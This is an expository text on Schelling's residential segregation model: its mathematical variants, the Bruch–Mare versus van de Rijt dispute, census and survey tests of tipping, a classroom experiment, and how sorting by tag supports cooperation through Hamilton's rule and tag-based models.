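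When the threshold is higher than (w + 1)/(2w + 1), which is just over one half, the agent at the end of a long run is never content. It has w matching neighbours on one side and none on the other, so its type, counting itself, makes up only w + 1 of the 2w + 1 agents in its neighbourhood. Borders between runs keep shifting, and only complete segregation is permanent once reached.

These results are for a ring, but a city is closer to a grid. Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues proved in *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (2015) that one-colour regions in two dimensions can also grow exponentially with the area of an agent's neighbourhood, for thresholds slightly below one half. *Unperturbed Schelling segregation in two or three dimensions* (2015) extends the error-free analysis to three dimensions.

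### What rare mistakes change

Earlier work had reached a different conclusion, that the ring ends up completely segregated. The economist H. Peyton Young obtained this result by allowing agents to make mistakes. As Brandt and colleagues describe his model, each agent looks only at its two immediate neighbours and wants at least one of them to match it. Two randomly chosen agents always trade places if the trade makes both content. They also make trades that leave one or both discontented, with a small probability that shrinks as the trade gets worse.

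Because of the mistakes, the process never stops for good, and any arrangement can eventually follow any other. Young called an arrangement stochastically stable if the share of time the process spends in it does not vanish as mistakes become ever rarer, and he found that these are the completely segregated arrangements. The economist Junfu Zhang developed the argument in several papers. In his models, the long-run probability of an arrangement follows the Boltzmann distribution from physics, falling exponentially with its energy, which here measures how mixed the arrangement is. The most segregated arrangements are therefore the most probable. Barmpalias and colleagues note that physicists had long studied closely related models of magnets.

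Ten red and ten blue agents can occupy the 20 places of a ring in 184,756 ways. Only 20 of these arrangements are completely segregated, with one run of each colour, while 810 have two runs of each. Suppose mistakes are rare enough that every two additional runs make an arrangement a thousand times less probable. The 20 segregated arrangements are then together about 25 times as probable as the 810 others, and the ring is segregated almost all the time. If the factor is only ten, the ring is usually mixed, because mixed arrangements are so much more numerous. With a thousand agents of each colour, there are about half a million four-run arrangements for every segregated one, so a factor of a thousand is no longer enough. In a large city, mistakes therefore have to be very rare for complete segregation to prevail.

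Firewalls freeze the ring in short runs unless agents sometimes make mistakes. Even then, a firewall breaks down only after an agent makes a move it would normally refuse, and the rarer such moves are, the longer this takes. The two bodies of work therefore agree, since one describes where the process first comes to rest and the other describes where it spends its time if it runs for long enough. Where it first comes to rest seems more relevant to a city, because people move house only a few times in their lives.

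### Agents that prefer a mixed neighbourhood

In *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited* (2003, published as a journal article in 2007), Pancs and Vriend studied what happens if every agent likes an even mixture best. They compared several preferences. The flat version is Schelling's threshold of one half, under which agents do not seek segregation but are just as satisfied with it as with an even mixture. In the peaked version, satisfaction is highest at half and declines as the agent's own group becomes a larger majority, but any such majority is still better than being in a minority. In the symmetric version, satisfaction also peaks at half, but a neighbourhood with 70% matching neighbours is exactly as good as one with 30%.

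At each step, one randomly chosen agent moves to the best position available anywhere, choosing at random among ties. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps on a 5 × 5 board with ten agents of each kind. The last column gives the number of clusters on a 100 × 100 board after 50 million steps in a single run.

| Preference | Clusters, small board | Same-tag share, small board | Clusters, large board |
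|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 7.8 | 47% | just over 2,000 |
| Flat | 2.1 | 80% | 3.6 |
| Peaked | 2.0 | 73% | 12 |
| Symmetric | 5.0 | 50% | about 1,700 |

Agents that all preferred a perfectly even mixture segregated almost as thoroughly as Schelling's did, unless they were indifferent between being in a majority and being in a minority. Pancs and Vriend conclude that the decisive feature is a preference for being in the majority over being in the minority. Evenly mixed sites are scarce and fill up, so an agent that moves later usually has to choose between a site where most neighbours share its tag and one where few do. Agents that prefer the majority site end up sorted by tag. The result was the same when satisfied agents stayed put, when all agents moved at once, and when the board had no edges.

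On a ring, by contrast, agents insert themselves between two others, as they did on Schelling's line. Pancs and Vriend proved that complete segregation is then the only long-run outcome for all these preferences, including the symmetric one. The theorem assumes equal numbers of each tag, and more agents of each tag than an agent has neighbours on one side. The proof relies on the border between a red run and a blue run. An agent that moves in there has only red neighbours on one side and only blue ones on the other, which is an exactly even mixture. The border remains after each move, so such places never run out. But each newcomer also lengthens the run of its own colour and pushes agents that were at the border into the interior, where neighbourhoods are less mixed. Once a ring of 20 agents with four neighbours on each side is completely segregated, only four agents have the even mixture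 they all want.

Eighteen arrangements of the same ring would give every agent an even mixture of neighbours. The process does not settle in any of them, because a fully satisfied agent may still move to an equally good place and upset its neighbours. Such moves probably also explain why complete segregation occurs here even with Schelling's flat preference, although his own line settled into short runs. Content agents stayed where they were in Schelling's model and in that of Brandt and colleagues. Whether content agents keep moving seems to matter more than whether agents swap places or insert themselves.

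### The dispute over graded preferences

An agent with a 50% threshold treats 49% and 51% like neighbors as quite different, but 51% and 100% as the same. Real people may respond more gradually. In an influential 2006 article, *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, the sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare replaced the threshold with graded preferences and reported that segregation largely disappeared. This implied that Schelling's result depended on an unrealistic assumption about individuals.

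Their model lets chance into the choice of a home. An agent chooses site j among the available ones with probability

P(j) = e^(βF(x_j)) / Σ_k e^(βF(x_k)),

where x_j is the share of same-tag neighbours at site j, F is the agent's preference, and the sum runs over all available sites. For a threshold preference, F is 1 if x is at least one half and 0 otherwise. For a linear preference, F is simply x. The number β sets the weight of preference against chance. At β = 0 agents choose blindly, and at very large β they always take the site they like best.

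In *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* (2008), a preprint of a comment published in 2009, van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy replicated the 2006 article's model with the same set-up, a grid of 500 by 500 sites with 15% vacancies, 24 neighbours per agent and a million iterations. The 2006 article had reported low segregation for linear preferences from β = 1 to β = 55, but had illustrated them at β = 1, where chance plays a large part. With threshold preferences and half of the available sites above the threshold, an agent at β = 1 still picks a site below it 27% of the time. In the replication, linear preferences also left the city mixed at β = 1. At β = 55, however, the dissimilarity index rose by 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1, and linear preferences produced more segregation than thresholds did.

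To check their result, van de Rijt and colleagues analysed a simplified model with two neighbourhoods, which the 2006 article had also used. Because the two groups mirror each other, a single number m describes the state, the share of one group that lives in the first neighbourhood. It changes according to

m(t+1) = e^(βm(t)) / (e^(βm(t)) + e^(β(1−m(t)))).

An exactly even split, m = 0.5, stays even. A small departure from it is multiplied by β/2 at each step, so it shrinks if β is below 2 and grows if β is above 2. When β is 1, a share that starts at 60% falls to 55% and then 52%. When β is 3, it rises to 65%, 71% and 77%, and eventually settles at 93%. Linear preferences can therefore keep a city mixed only when chance is strong enough (β below 2).

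Bruch and Mare (2008), in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, replied to their critics that they had found an error in their code and that their original findings for linear preferences at different values of β were wrong. They also accepted that realistic preferences, estimated from a survey in Detroit, can lead to high segregation. The critics were therefore right that Schelling's result does not require a threshold.

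Bruch and Mare maintained that the shape of the preference still matters. When chance is strong, mistakes accumulate under linear preferences. If a white household moves into a Black neighbourhood by chance, the neighbourhood becomes slightly more attractive to the next white household. Under a threshold preference, a single arrival almost never has this effect. Thresholds therefore produce more segregation than linear preferences when β is below about 5. Van de Rijt and colleagues had agreed and called this a significant discovery.

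Bruch and Mare also argue in their reply that, at high values of β, linear preferences make the city segregate faster but don't change the final level. With them, a household with 60% matching neighbours still prefers 80%, whereas under a threshold it is indifferent between the two. At β = 55 the linear version reached its maximum after about 3 million iterations, while the threshold version was still catching up after 20 million. Bruch and Mare conclude that the critics stopped their simulations too early. They are right about the final state, but this may matter little in practice. The grid holds about 212,500 agents, so if each iteration gives one agent a chance to move, 20 million iterations give each agent more than 90 chances on average. Real households would still be in the period when the two preferences give different results.

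The two sides also disagreed about agents that like diversity. Van de Rijt and colleagues tested a preference that rises linearly until half the neighbours match, then falls. An all-matching neighbourhood was worth a quarter of the peak value, and an all-different one was worth nothing. When chance had little influence, the city segregated. A second population, which considered any share of matching neighbours from a quarter to three-quarters ideal, stayed mixed. The first population's segregation disappeared when the modellers reduced the value of an all-matching neighbourhood towards zero, as expected if asymmetry in preferences drives segregation, as Pancs and Vriend believed.

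Bruch and Mare objected that the peaked preference is artificial, because only an exact half-and-half mix satisfies it and one new neighbour is enough to upset that mix. Black respondents in the Detroit survey were roughly indifferent over a wide range of mixtures, and at least 85% were willing to live in neighbourhoods anywhere from 29% to 86% white. The dissimilarity index was only about 0.1 when both groups in the model had these preferences, but very high when both had the preferences of white respondents. A wide range of acceptable mixtures protects integration, since a neighbourhood's mixture can change a little without anyone wanting to leave. Bruch and Mare leave open how wide the range has to be.

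### Where sorting is weak or absent

A population stays mixed when thresholds are below the critical value, when chance plays a large role, when preferences on a board are symmetric, or when agents accept a wide range of mixtures. It can also stay mixed when agents are very demanding. In 20 of the 54 versions that Boke and colleagues simulated, segregation appears at the critical threshold and disappears at a higher one, usually between 50% and 80%.

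Segregation disappears at high thresholds for two opposite reasons, depending on the movement rule. If agents accept only sites that meet their threshold, a high threshold leaves them almost no sites to move to. On a half-full grid with 157 neighbours per agent, a site with 70% matching neighbours lies five standard deviations above the average, and a random map is unlikely to contain even one. Almost all agents are therefore discontented but unable to move. The modellers calculated the threshold at which the expected number of suitable sites falls below one, and it matched the threshold at which segregation disappeared. If agents instead accept any vacancy, they never stop moving, and the few that find a suitable site soon lose it because the agents around them keep changing.

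Neither failure occurs when agents accept any site better than their current one. A discontented agent that wants 80% of its neighbours to share its tag can then move from a neighbourhood with 48% to one with 55%, which makes the new neighbourhood more attractive to others of its tag. Small clusters that form by chance grow, and segregation persists at high thresholds. Fourteen of the 54 versions have a lower critical value but no upper one.

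Ten versions never show clear segregation at any threshold. They combine nearest-first search with another rule that hinders sorting, such as accepting any vacancy or inspecting only one site before giving up. The nearest vacancy usually has much the same neighbours as the agent's present site, so an agent that looks no further rarely improves its position. Under random search, inspecting only one site makes little difference except on very full grids, because most discontented agents find a better place at the first attempt. In the remaining ten versions, agents favour nearer sites but can also move to distant ones, and the outcome depends on how far they typically look.

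Close to a critical threshold, the same settings can produce different outcomes. Boke and colleagues repeated some simulations up to 20 times with different random starting maps and found that, at some settings, the population segregated in some runs and stayed close to its starting arrangement in others.

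## Tests of the model with real people

Schelling's experiments show that mild preferences can separate a population, but not whether they did so in Chicago or Los Angeles. That depends on what residents want, how they respond when their neighbours change, and whether anything besides their own choices kept them apart. Researchers have looked for evidence in surveys, census records, and games where people take the place of the agents.

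### Preferences from surveys

Schelling made up his agents' preferences. The geographer W. A. V. Clark (1991), in *Residential preferences and neighborhood racial segregation*, tested the model against preferences people had stated in surveys. Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, cite his article as part of the evidence that white Americans prefer a minority share of around 10% and strongly avoid neighbourhoods where it exceeds 25%.

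Clark and the sociologist Mark Fossett report in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* (2008) that Black respondents in Detroit and other cities generally liked an even mixture best, which few white respondents wanted. They also used a Los Angeles survey that asked people to choose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian households for an ideal neighbourhood of 15 homes, with their own in the middle. 60% of Black respondents gave their own group at least three of the eight adjacent homes, as did 66% of Hispanic, 72% of white and 75% of Asian respondents. Four groups cannot each make up about half of the same neighbourhood, so no mixture matches everyone's ideal.

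To see what such preferences would produce, Clark and Fossett simulated a city with three groups of almost equal size, one of them richer than the other two. Households gave equal weight to good housing, affluent neighbours and a target share of their own group among the 40 nearest homes. Segregation stayed low when the target was 20%. It quickly became high when the target was 40%, and higher targets increased it only a little. When the target is below about a third, which is each group's share of the population, every household can meet it in a neighbourhood with the same mix as the city. The two poorer groups also separated from each other, as minorities do in real cities. Clark and Fossett point out that we would not expect this separation from discrimination by white people.

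The weak step in Clark and Fossett's argument is treating people's ideal mix as the threshold at which they would leave. Someone whose ideal is four matching neighbours out of eight may be willing to live with two, and the survey question did not ask when people would leave. In Bruch and Mare's Detroit data, described earlier, most Black respondents accepted a wide range of mixtures, which shows how far an ideal can be from a threshold. If real thresholds in Los Angeles were nearer 20% than 40%, Clark and Fossett's simulations would predict a mixed city.

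William Easterly's *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence* (2009) cites two surveys that come closer to asking about limits. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 25% of white respondents said they would move if Black people came into their neighbourhood in great numbers, down from 73% in 1966. In a survey of four cities, only 30% of white respondents were willing to move into a neighbourhood that was 53% Black. The questions are worded differently, but the answers suggest that many people would stay in a neighbourhood they would not choose to enter. Schelling's agents have one threshold for both decisions. If people are stricter about entering than about leaving, a neighbourhood can lose its white residents without any flight, because they move away at the usual rate and few white newcomers replace them.

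A minority's modest preference can require a good deal of segregation. Suppose a city is 20% Black and every Black household lives in a neighbourhood that is exactly half Black. Those neighbourhoods contain all the Black residents and a quarter of the white residents, and the other three-quarters live in all-white areas. The dissimilarity index is then 0.75, although nobody wants more than an even mixture. Clark and Fossett call this the paradox of weak minority preferences.

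How far people move also affects segregation. In *Residential preferences and residential choices in a multiethnic context*, Clark concluded that own-group preferences combined with short local moves were likely to maintain existing separation. Short moves hindered sorting in the simulations by Boke and colleagues, but those started from a random map. In a city that is already divided, a household that moves a few streets usually stays in its own group's area.

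### Tipping points in the census

Card and colleagues looked for tipping in US census tracts, which are areas of about 4,000 people. For each decade from 1970 to 2000, they compared the change in a tract's white population with its minority share (the percentage of residents who were nonwhite or Hispanic) at the start of the decade. If neighbourhoods tip, white population growth should drop abruptly at some minority share. In Chicago in the 1970s, the drop occurred at a minority share between 5% and 6%. Tracts just below that level gained white residents on average, while tracts just above it lost many.

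Anyone who searches noisy data for a sudden drop is likely to find one. The economists therefore used a random two-thirds of each city's tracts to locate the likely tipping point, then measured the drop in the remaining third. They took the tipping point to be the minority share at which a tract's white population grew at the city's average rate. The table gives their results, with the drop as a percentage of the tract's initial population.

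| Decade | Metropolitan areas in sample | Average tipping point | Drop in white population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 104 | 11.9% minority | 12.1 points |
| 1980–1990 | 113 | 13.5% minority | 13.6 points |
| 1990–2000 | 114 | 14.5% minority | 7.3 points |

The estimates of these drops control for differences in income, unemployment and housing between tracts, and a second method of locating the tipping points gave similar figures. The pattern was not universal; in Pittsburgh in the 1980s, white population growth changed smoothly with the minority share. Tipping points were higher in cities where white residents expressed more tolerant attitudes, as expected if preferences drive the process.

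At the tipping point, total population growth fell by 10 percentage points in the 1970s and 15 in the 1980s, while minority population growth hardly changed, so minority households did not simply replace white ones. Builders put up far fewer new homes in tracts beyond the tipping point, but existing homes did not disappear any faster. Part of the measured tipping is therefore white households not moving in, which fits the survey evidence that people are stricter about moving into a neighborhood than about staying in one.

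The results are good evidence that white households respond sharply to the composition of a neighbourhood, but weaker evidence that mild preferences are responsible. A neighbourhood with a 12% minority share is still 88% white, so households that avoid it because of that share want far more than half their neighbours to be like them. But Schelling showed that a few such households can be enough to tip a neighbourhood, so the tipping point alone does not show how many households have such strong preferences.

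### Easterly's contrary result

Easterly used the same database to follow 41,321 tracts from 1970 to 2000 and concluded that the tipping model largely fails. In his version of the model, each white household leaves if the white share falls below its own minimum. A neighbourhood above the tipping point should therefore stay white or become whiter, and one below it should lose its white residents. He fitted a smooth curve relating each tract's white share in 1970 to the change in that share over the next 30 years.

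The curve had no such tipping point. White shares fell in mostly white tracts, no matter how white they had been, and rose only where they had been very low. When Easterly let the height of the curve differ between 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point. Nearly 10% of tracts did lose at least 50 percentage points of white share. But population density strongly predicted how white shares changed, and Easterly attributes the change mainly to white households moving from central cities and inner suburbs to outer suburbs. Over the same period, the dissimilarity index between white and nonwhite residents fell from 0.75 to 0.53.

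The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Easterly measured white share, while Card and colleagues measured growth in the white population. White share can fall while the white population grows. Card and colleagues found that in the 1970s, tracts with a minority share below 5% grew by 31% on average, and white residents accounted for 25 points of that. A tract that began 98% white and grew at these rates would end 94% white, with more white residents than before. The metropolitan nonwhite population nearly tripled between 1970 and 2000, so white shares fell almost everywhere.

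Easterly's curve also has the same shape in every metropolitan area. Card and colleagues found that tipping points varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9 to 10 percentage points, and a single curve fitted to many sudden drops at different minority shares will slope gently. Their model also doesn't require white neighbourhoods to stay white. Below the tipping point, a neighbourhood can have a stable mixture, with the minority share rising gradually as more minority households want to move in.

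Easterly argues more convincingly that a sudden drop does not show where a neighbourhood ends up. He imagines three equal groups of white households that want neighbourhoods at least 30%, 60% and 90% white. If the most demanding third leaves and nonwhite households take its place, the neighbourhood is two-thirds white, which suits the other two groups, so the tipping stops at a new mixture. The full collapse in Schelling's example happens only if people's limits are close enough together for each departure to trigger the next.

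Easterly allows that tipping may better describe neighbourhoods before 1970. Kollmann, Marsiglio and Suardi (2018) cite Shertzer and Walsh's estimate that white flight explains between 34% and 50% of the rise in segregation from 1910 to 1930. They also cite Boustan's estimate that, from 1910 to 1940, each Black newcomer to a northern city caused 2.7 white residents to leave. These estimates suggest that individual moves played a large part in American segregation, but they don't show whether the people who left had mild preferences.

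### Students in place of agents

Experiments let researchers set people's preferences, which they can only estimate in a city, and see whether the predicted pattern follows. Tsvetkova, Nilsson and colleagues did this with high-school classes in Sweden in *An experimental study of segregation mechanisms* (2016). They knew of only one earlier experiment, a small one with positions along a line. Each student used a tablet to move a coloured avatar around a six-by-six grid on a shared screen. Students could talk, saw their scores change as they played, and knew that the researchers would show everyone's total at the end. Only their final position in each game counted.

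Each class played four games in random order, with a different scoring rule in each. The researchers compared the results with those of simulated agents that chose the best position within reach.

| Points for | Simulated agents | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Enough similar neighbours | Segregated | Slightly more segregated |
| A diverse neighbourhood | Mixed | Mixed |
| Some similar neighbours, but also diversity | Highly segregated | Mostly mixed |
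| Neighbours all similar or all different | Less segregated than the students | More segregated, with lower scores |

The first game supports Schelling, since the students quickly divided the grid between the two colours. The third game tested Pancs and Vriend's finding that agents can segregate even if they like a mixture best. In the simulation, a few agents formed a border with the ideal mixture on both sides, and the rest settled behind it among their own colour, where they scored more than they would have on the other side. The students, however, kept moving whenever their score was less than perfect, and they seemed to choose their direction at random. When the researchers gave the simulated agents these two habits, the predictions came closer to what the students had done.

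In the fourth game, separate blocks would have given nearly everyone a high score, and some students called for them. But one or two players of the other colour could spoil a block, and they had no reason to leave, because a player surrounded entirely by the other colour also scored full marks. No class separated completely, and three formed or nearly formed a chessboard pattern.

The students paid nothing to move. Tsvetkova and colleagues compare the game to choosing whom to talk to at a party or where to sit in an office without fixed desks, and expect little segregation in such settings if people value some diversity. Moving is expensive for households, and they seldom leave a neighbourhood they find good enough for a better one, so they may behave more like the simulated agents than the students did.

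### Law, organised exclusion and income

Many critics accept the model's logic but reject it as an account of how segregation arose. Farrell (2008), in *Collective Action and Racial Segregation*, quotes a fellow blogger who objects that people enforced and sustained segregation collectively, so it was not just a by-product of innocuous choices. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with origins of racial segregation" in America. Schelling's claim was more modest than the one they attack. He had set aside organised exclusion and economic sorting, and allowed that both might matter more than the individual choices he studied.

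Clark and Fossett agree that coercion and institutional practices separated people involuntarily, for example through racial covenants, which were clauses in property deeds that barred members of particular groups. They expect existing preferences to keep cities from integrating quickly after such practices had largely ended. This is compatible with Shalizi's view, because a process that did not create a pattern can still preserve it. In Schelling's bounded area, even quite tolerant people did not want to be the first of their colour to enter, so a neighbourhood that a law had made one-colour could stay segregated after the law's repeal.

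Preferences may result from exclusion. Clark and Fossett list several possible sources, including attachment to a group's culture and the expectation that other groups will be unwelcoming or hostile. They argue that the source makes no difference to the simulation, since households with the same preferences make the same choices. But the source does matter for explaining segregation. If Black households want Black neighbours because they expect hostility elsewhere, a decline in hostility would change the preference, and a model with fixed preferences would not capture that change.

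In Clark and Fossett's simulations, the two poorer groups earned 30% less on average than the richer one. Income had only a limited effect on ethnic segregation, but it did concentrate the poorer groups in the poorer centre of the city. In an essay published by the Hoover Institution, Clark expected integration to increase as the racial income gap narrowed. But he doubted that the dissimilarity index would fall much below 0.30, because differences in wealth, preferences and the structure of urban housing would still separate people.

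The barriers that divide a city may also influence segregation. *Misalignment between residential segregation of non-EU migrants and urban barriers* (Spierenburg, Ralon-Santizo and colleagues, 2026) examined 520 cities in eight western European countries. Earlier research had found that segregation often followed such barriers where governments had explicitly imposed segregation. In these cities, where markets and residential preferences drive segregation, the match varied from one city to another. The study does not estimate thresholds, so it tests where segregation occurs but not whether Schelling's mechanism produces it.

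It may be impossible to say what percentage of a city's segregation is due to preferences. Clark and Fossett note that a factor can have a large effect alone but a small one when other factors are already present. Suppose that preferences alone would give a city a dissimilarity index of 0.7, that discrimination alone would do the same, and that the two together would give 0.75. Adding preferences to a city with neither raises the index by 0.7, but removing them from a city with both lowers it by only 0.05. The same is true of discrimination, so a researcher who removed one factor at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

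## When sorting by tag helps cooperators

Preferences, laws and differences in income can all separate a population by tag. The donation game without tags is the easiest starting point for working out when helping is advantageous in such a population.

### How often cooperators must meet

Only cooperators pay c, but anyone can receive b from a partner that cooperates. Let P(C|C) be the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and P(C|D) the chance that a defector's partner does. A cooperator then earns b × P(C|C) − c per meeting on average, and a defector earns b × P(C|D). The difference is b × [P(C|C) − P(C|D)] − c. The part in square brackets is the strategy assortment, r, so cooperators earn more than defectors when

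rb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, r has to exceed one third.

The two chances constrain each other, because every meeting of a cooperator with a defector is also a meeting of a defector with a cooperator. If a share p of the population cooperates, it follows that

P(C|C) = r + (1 − r)p and P(C|D) = (1 − r)p.

Sorting by tag works as if each agent met someone with its own strategy with probability r and otherwise met a random member of the population. Suppose 60% of agents cooperate and r is 0.5. A cooperator then meets another cooperator 80% of the time and earns 1.4, while a defector meets a cooperator 30% of the time and earns 0.9. If r is only 0.2, the cooperator earns 1.04 and the defector 1.44.

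Assortment also helps cooperation get started. When cooperators are very rare and meetings are random, they almost never meet one another, but with assortment r they do so with probability r, however rare they are. Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza (1982), in *Assortment of encounters and evolution of cooperativeness*, introduced non-random meetings because existing theory, which assumed random encounters, had trouble explaining how some social behaviours begin to evolve. They argued that random encounters seem to be rare in nature, since family, social structure, customs and habits all influence who meets whom. Bergstrom (2001), in *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation*, analysed prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperators are more likely than others to meet a cooperator, with examples from biological and cultural evolution.

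### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton had arrived at the same inequality by studying relatives. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), his r is the coefficient of relationship, the expected fraction of one relative's genes that are copies of the other's, inherited from a common ancestor. It is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for first cousins. Hamilton found that natural selection favours helping a relative if the benefit is more than 1/r times the cost. In his example, everyone would give up their life to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins, but no one would do so for a single person.

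The two meanings of r coincide when relatives help each other. Consider a gene that makes its carrier help a full sibling. Half of the time, the sibling has a copy from the same parent, and otherwise is no more likely to carry the gene than anyone else. The probability that the sibling carries the gene is therefore r + (1 − r)p, with r equal to one half. Kinship is one way of producing strategy assortment, and anything else that brings cooperators together also produces it. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* calculates the assortment between relatives for both genes and culturally acquired behaviour.

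Hamilton's version is an approximation that assumes selection is slow. He warned that it does not apply to new mutations, because a relative may not carry a gene that has just appeared. The payoff calculation is exact at any moment, but r can change as one strategy spreads.

### Neighbours who share a tag

Tags now come back in. A share s of a red agent's neighbours are red, and blue agents never help red ones. An ethnocentric red agent pays c in a share s of its contacts. If a share x of its red neighbours are also ethnocentric, its average payoff per contact is

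s(bx − c).

A red egoist pays nothing. If a share y of its red neighbours are ethnocentric, it earns

s × b × y.

The ethnocentric agent therefore does better by s[b(x − y) − c]. The factor s changes the size of this gap but not which agent is ahead. The ethnocentric agent is ahead when b(x − y) exceeds c, which is the earlier condition with r measured among neighbours of the same tag. The table uses b = 3 and c = 1.

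| Ethnocentrics among red neighbours (x of an ethnocentric, y of an egoist) | s | Ethnocentric earns | Egoist earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5, y = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| x = 0.5, y = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| x = 0.9, y = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| x = 0.9, y = 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

In the first two rows, both kinds of agent have the same mix of red neighbours, and more sorting widens the egoist's lead from 0.5 to 0.8. Egoists and ethnocentric agents treat blue neighbours the same way and differ only in how they treat red ones, so the more red neighbours they have, the more often the egoist avoids the cost of helping. In the last two rows, ethnocentric agents mostly live beside one another, and the same increase in sorting widens their lead from 0.25 to 0.4.

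Measuring r over all contacts would be misleading here. In the third row, an ethnocentric agent receives help in 45% of its contacts and an egoist in 20%. The difference of 0.25, multiplied by 3, is 0.75, which is less than the cost of 1 and suggests that the egoist should be ahead. But the ethnocentric agent helps in only half of its contacts, so its average cost is 0.5 per contact and it is ahead of the egoist.

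The calculation assumes that both kinds of red agent have the same s. If egoists tend to live near the border with the blue area, s no longer cancels. Suppose 80% of each red agent's red neighbours are ethnocentric. Ethnocentric agents with s = 0.9 then earn 1.26, slightly more than the 1.20 that egoists earn with s = 0.5, even though x and y are equal.

### What more sorting does change

Sorting also helps a cooperative tag group compete with a group of egoists that has another tag. Each act of help within the red group takes c from one member and gives b to another. If a share f of the red agents are ethnocentric, the group therefore earns an average of sf(b − c) per contact, whoever receives the help. When half are ethnocentric, this average is 0.5 at s = 0.5 and 0.8 at s = 0.8. A blue group of egoists only earns nothing at any value of s. Red agents therefore multiply faster than blue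 ones, and sorting increases their advantage, even while the share of egoists within the red group is growing.

Sorting helps most when the cooperative group is small. Five red ethnocentric agents in a randomly mixed population of 100 meet each other in 4% of their contacts and earn 0.08 per contact. If they sort until s is 0.8, they earn 1.6 per contact, about twenty times as much.

Sorting reduces an ethnocentric agent's advantage over a universal cooperator of the same tag. With the same neighbours, the two receive the same amount of help, but the universal cooperator loses c in every contact, while the ethnocentric agent loses c only in the share s of contacts that are with its own tag. The ethnocentric agent saves an average of (1 − s)c per contact. With c = 1, this is 0.5 at s = 0.5 and 0.2 at s = 0.8. The saving is zero when sorting is complete, because the agent then never meets outsiders.

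### How a tag comes to predict a strategy

If helpers are equally common in every tag group, sorting by tag cannot bring them together. If they are more common in one group, it can, and the amount is easy to calculate when the two groups are equally large, strategies are randomly mixed within each, and cooperators help everyone. Strategy assortment is then

r = (2s − 1) × ρ²,

where 2s − 1 is the degree of sorting on the scale from 0 to 1, and ρ is the correlation between tag and strategy across the population. Suppose that 90% of red agents and 10% of blue agents are cooperators. Then ρ² is 0.64, and at s = 0.8 the assortment is 0.6 × 0.64, or 0.38. That is just enough for helping to pay when b = 3 and c = 1. If the proportions are 80% and 20%, ρ² falls to 0.36, and the assortment at s = 0.8 is only 0.22, so egoists earn more.

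Common descent can create a correlation between tag and strategy. If a helpful red agent has many offspring that inherit both its colour and its strategy, red agents will be more helpful than others, even though colour itself has no effect on helping. Imitation works in the same way when people copy a successful person's accent or dress along with their behaviour. Hamilton suggested in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964) that animals that seldom move far from their birthplace could use familiar looks as a sign of kinship, since their neighbours are mostly relatives and tend to look alike.

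Hamilton also considered a case in which kinship is unnecessary. A group of linked genes might produce a visible feature, the ability to notice it in others, and a tendency to help those who have it. Biologists call this the green-beard effect. The *csA* gene of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* is close to a green beard. It produces a protein that makes cells adhere to each other, and carriers preferentially help other carriers. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (McAvity, Bristow and colleagues, 2011) describes the more general armpit effect, in which different genes control the tag and the response to it, so an agent can have the tag without the helpful behaviour.

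A correlation created by descent can also disappear. An egoist may arise by mutation in a red family, or a blue egoist may acquire the red tag. The first red egoist has only helpers around it, so y is as high as x, and the assortment among red agents is close to zero even if they are closely related. Hamilton made the same point about clones, where a new selfish mutant has an immediate advantage because no other individual carries the mutation.

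The red tag stops being a reliable sign of cooperation sooner when s is higher. If payoffs act as growth rates and strategies mix at random within the red group, the ratio of egoists to ethnocentrics grows in proportion to e^(sct), where t is time. With c = 1 and one egoist for every 99 ethnocentrics at the start, egoists equal ethnocentrics in number after 9.2 units of time at s = 0.5 and after 5.7 at s = 0.8. Stronger sorting makes the red group more successful, but it also lets egoists take over the group faster.

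### Cooperation without fixed positions

The correlation can sustain cooperation even if agents have no neighbourhoods. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated 100 agents that met at random. Each had a tolerance and a numerical tag between 0 and 1. An agent helped another if their tags differed by no more than the helper's tolerance. In each generation, every agent had three chances to help a randomly chosen recipient. Helping lowered the helper's score by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Each agent then compared its score with that of another random agent, and the higher scorer left an offspring with its own tag and tolerance. One offspring in ten received a new random tag, and one in ten a slightly altered tolerance. Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents helped on 73.6% of occasions.

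Agents began with random tolerances, averaging about 0.5, and helped about 67% of the time. The most tolerant soon lost out because they helped many agents that gave little back. By generation 70 of a typical run, average tolerance was 0.02 and the rate of helping had dropped to 43%. By then, a few small groups with nearly identical tags had formed by chance. Their members helped each other and multiplied until one group made up 75% to 80% of the population.

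A dominant cluster has few outsiders to refuse, so low tolerance brings little advantage, just as an ethnocentric agent saves less when s is high. Tolerance drifts upwards, from an average of 0.010 when a cluster becomes dominant to 0.027 at the end of its dominance. Then a mutant appears with a similar tag but much lower tolerance, so the cluster's members help it while it helps hardly anyone. Its descendants take over and the rate of helping falls, then recovers because they all inherit the same tag and help each other. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* reproduces these swings with only two tags and two levels of tolerance.

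This model has no tag sorting, scoring zero on the scale from 0 to 1. Once a cluster dominates, most of an agent's partners share its tag, but only because most of the population does. The tag provides information about descent. When a cluster first became dominant, 79% of its members had its most common tag, and ten generations later 97% did. By then, members that helped this core of agents with the same tag without being helped in return had died out.

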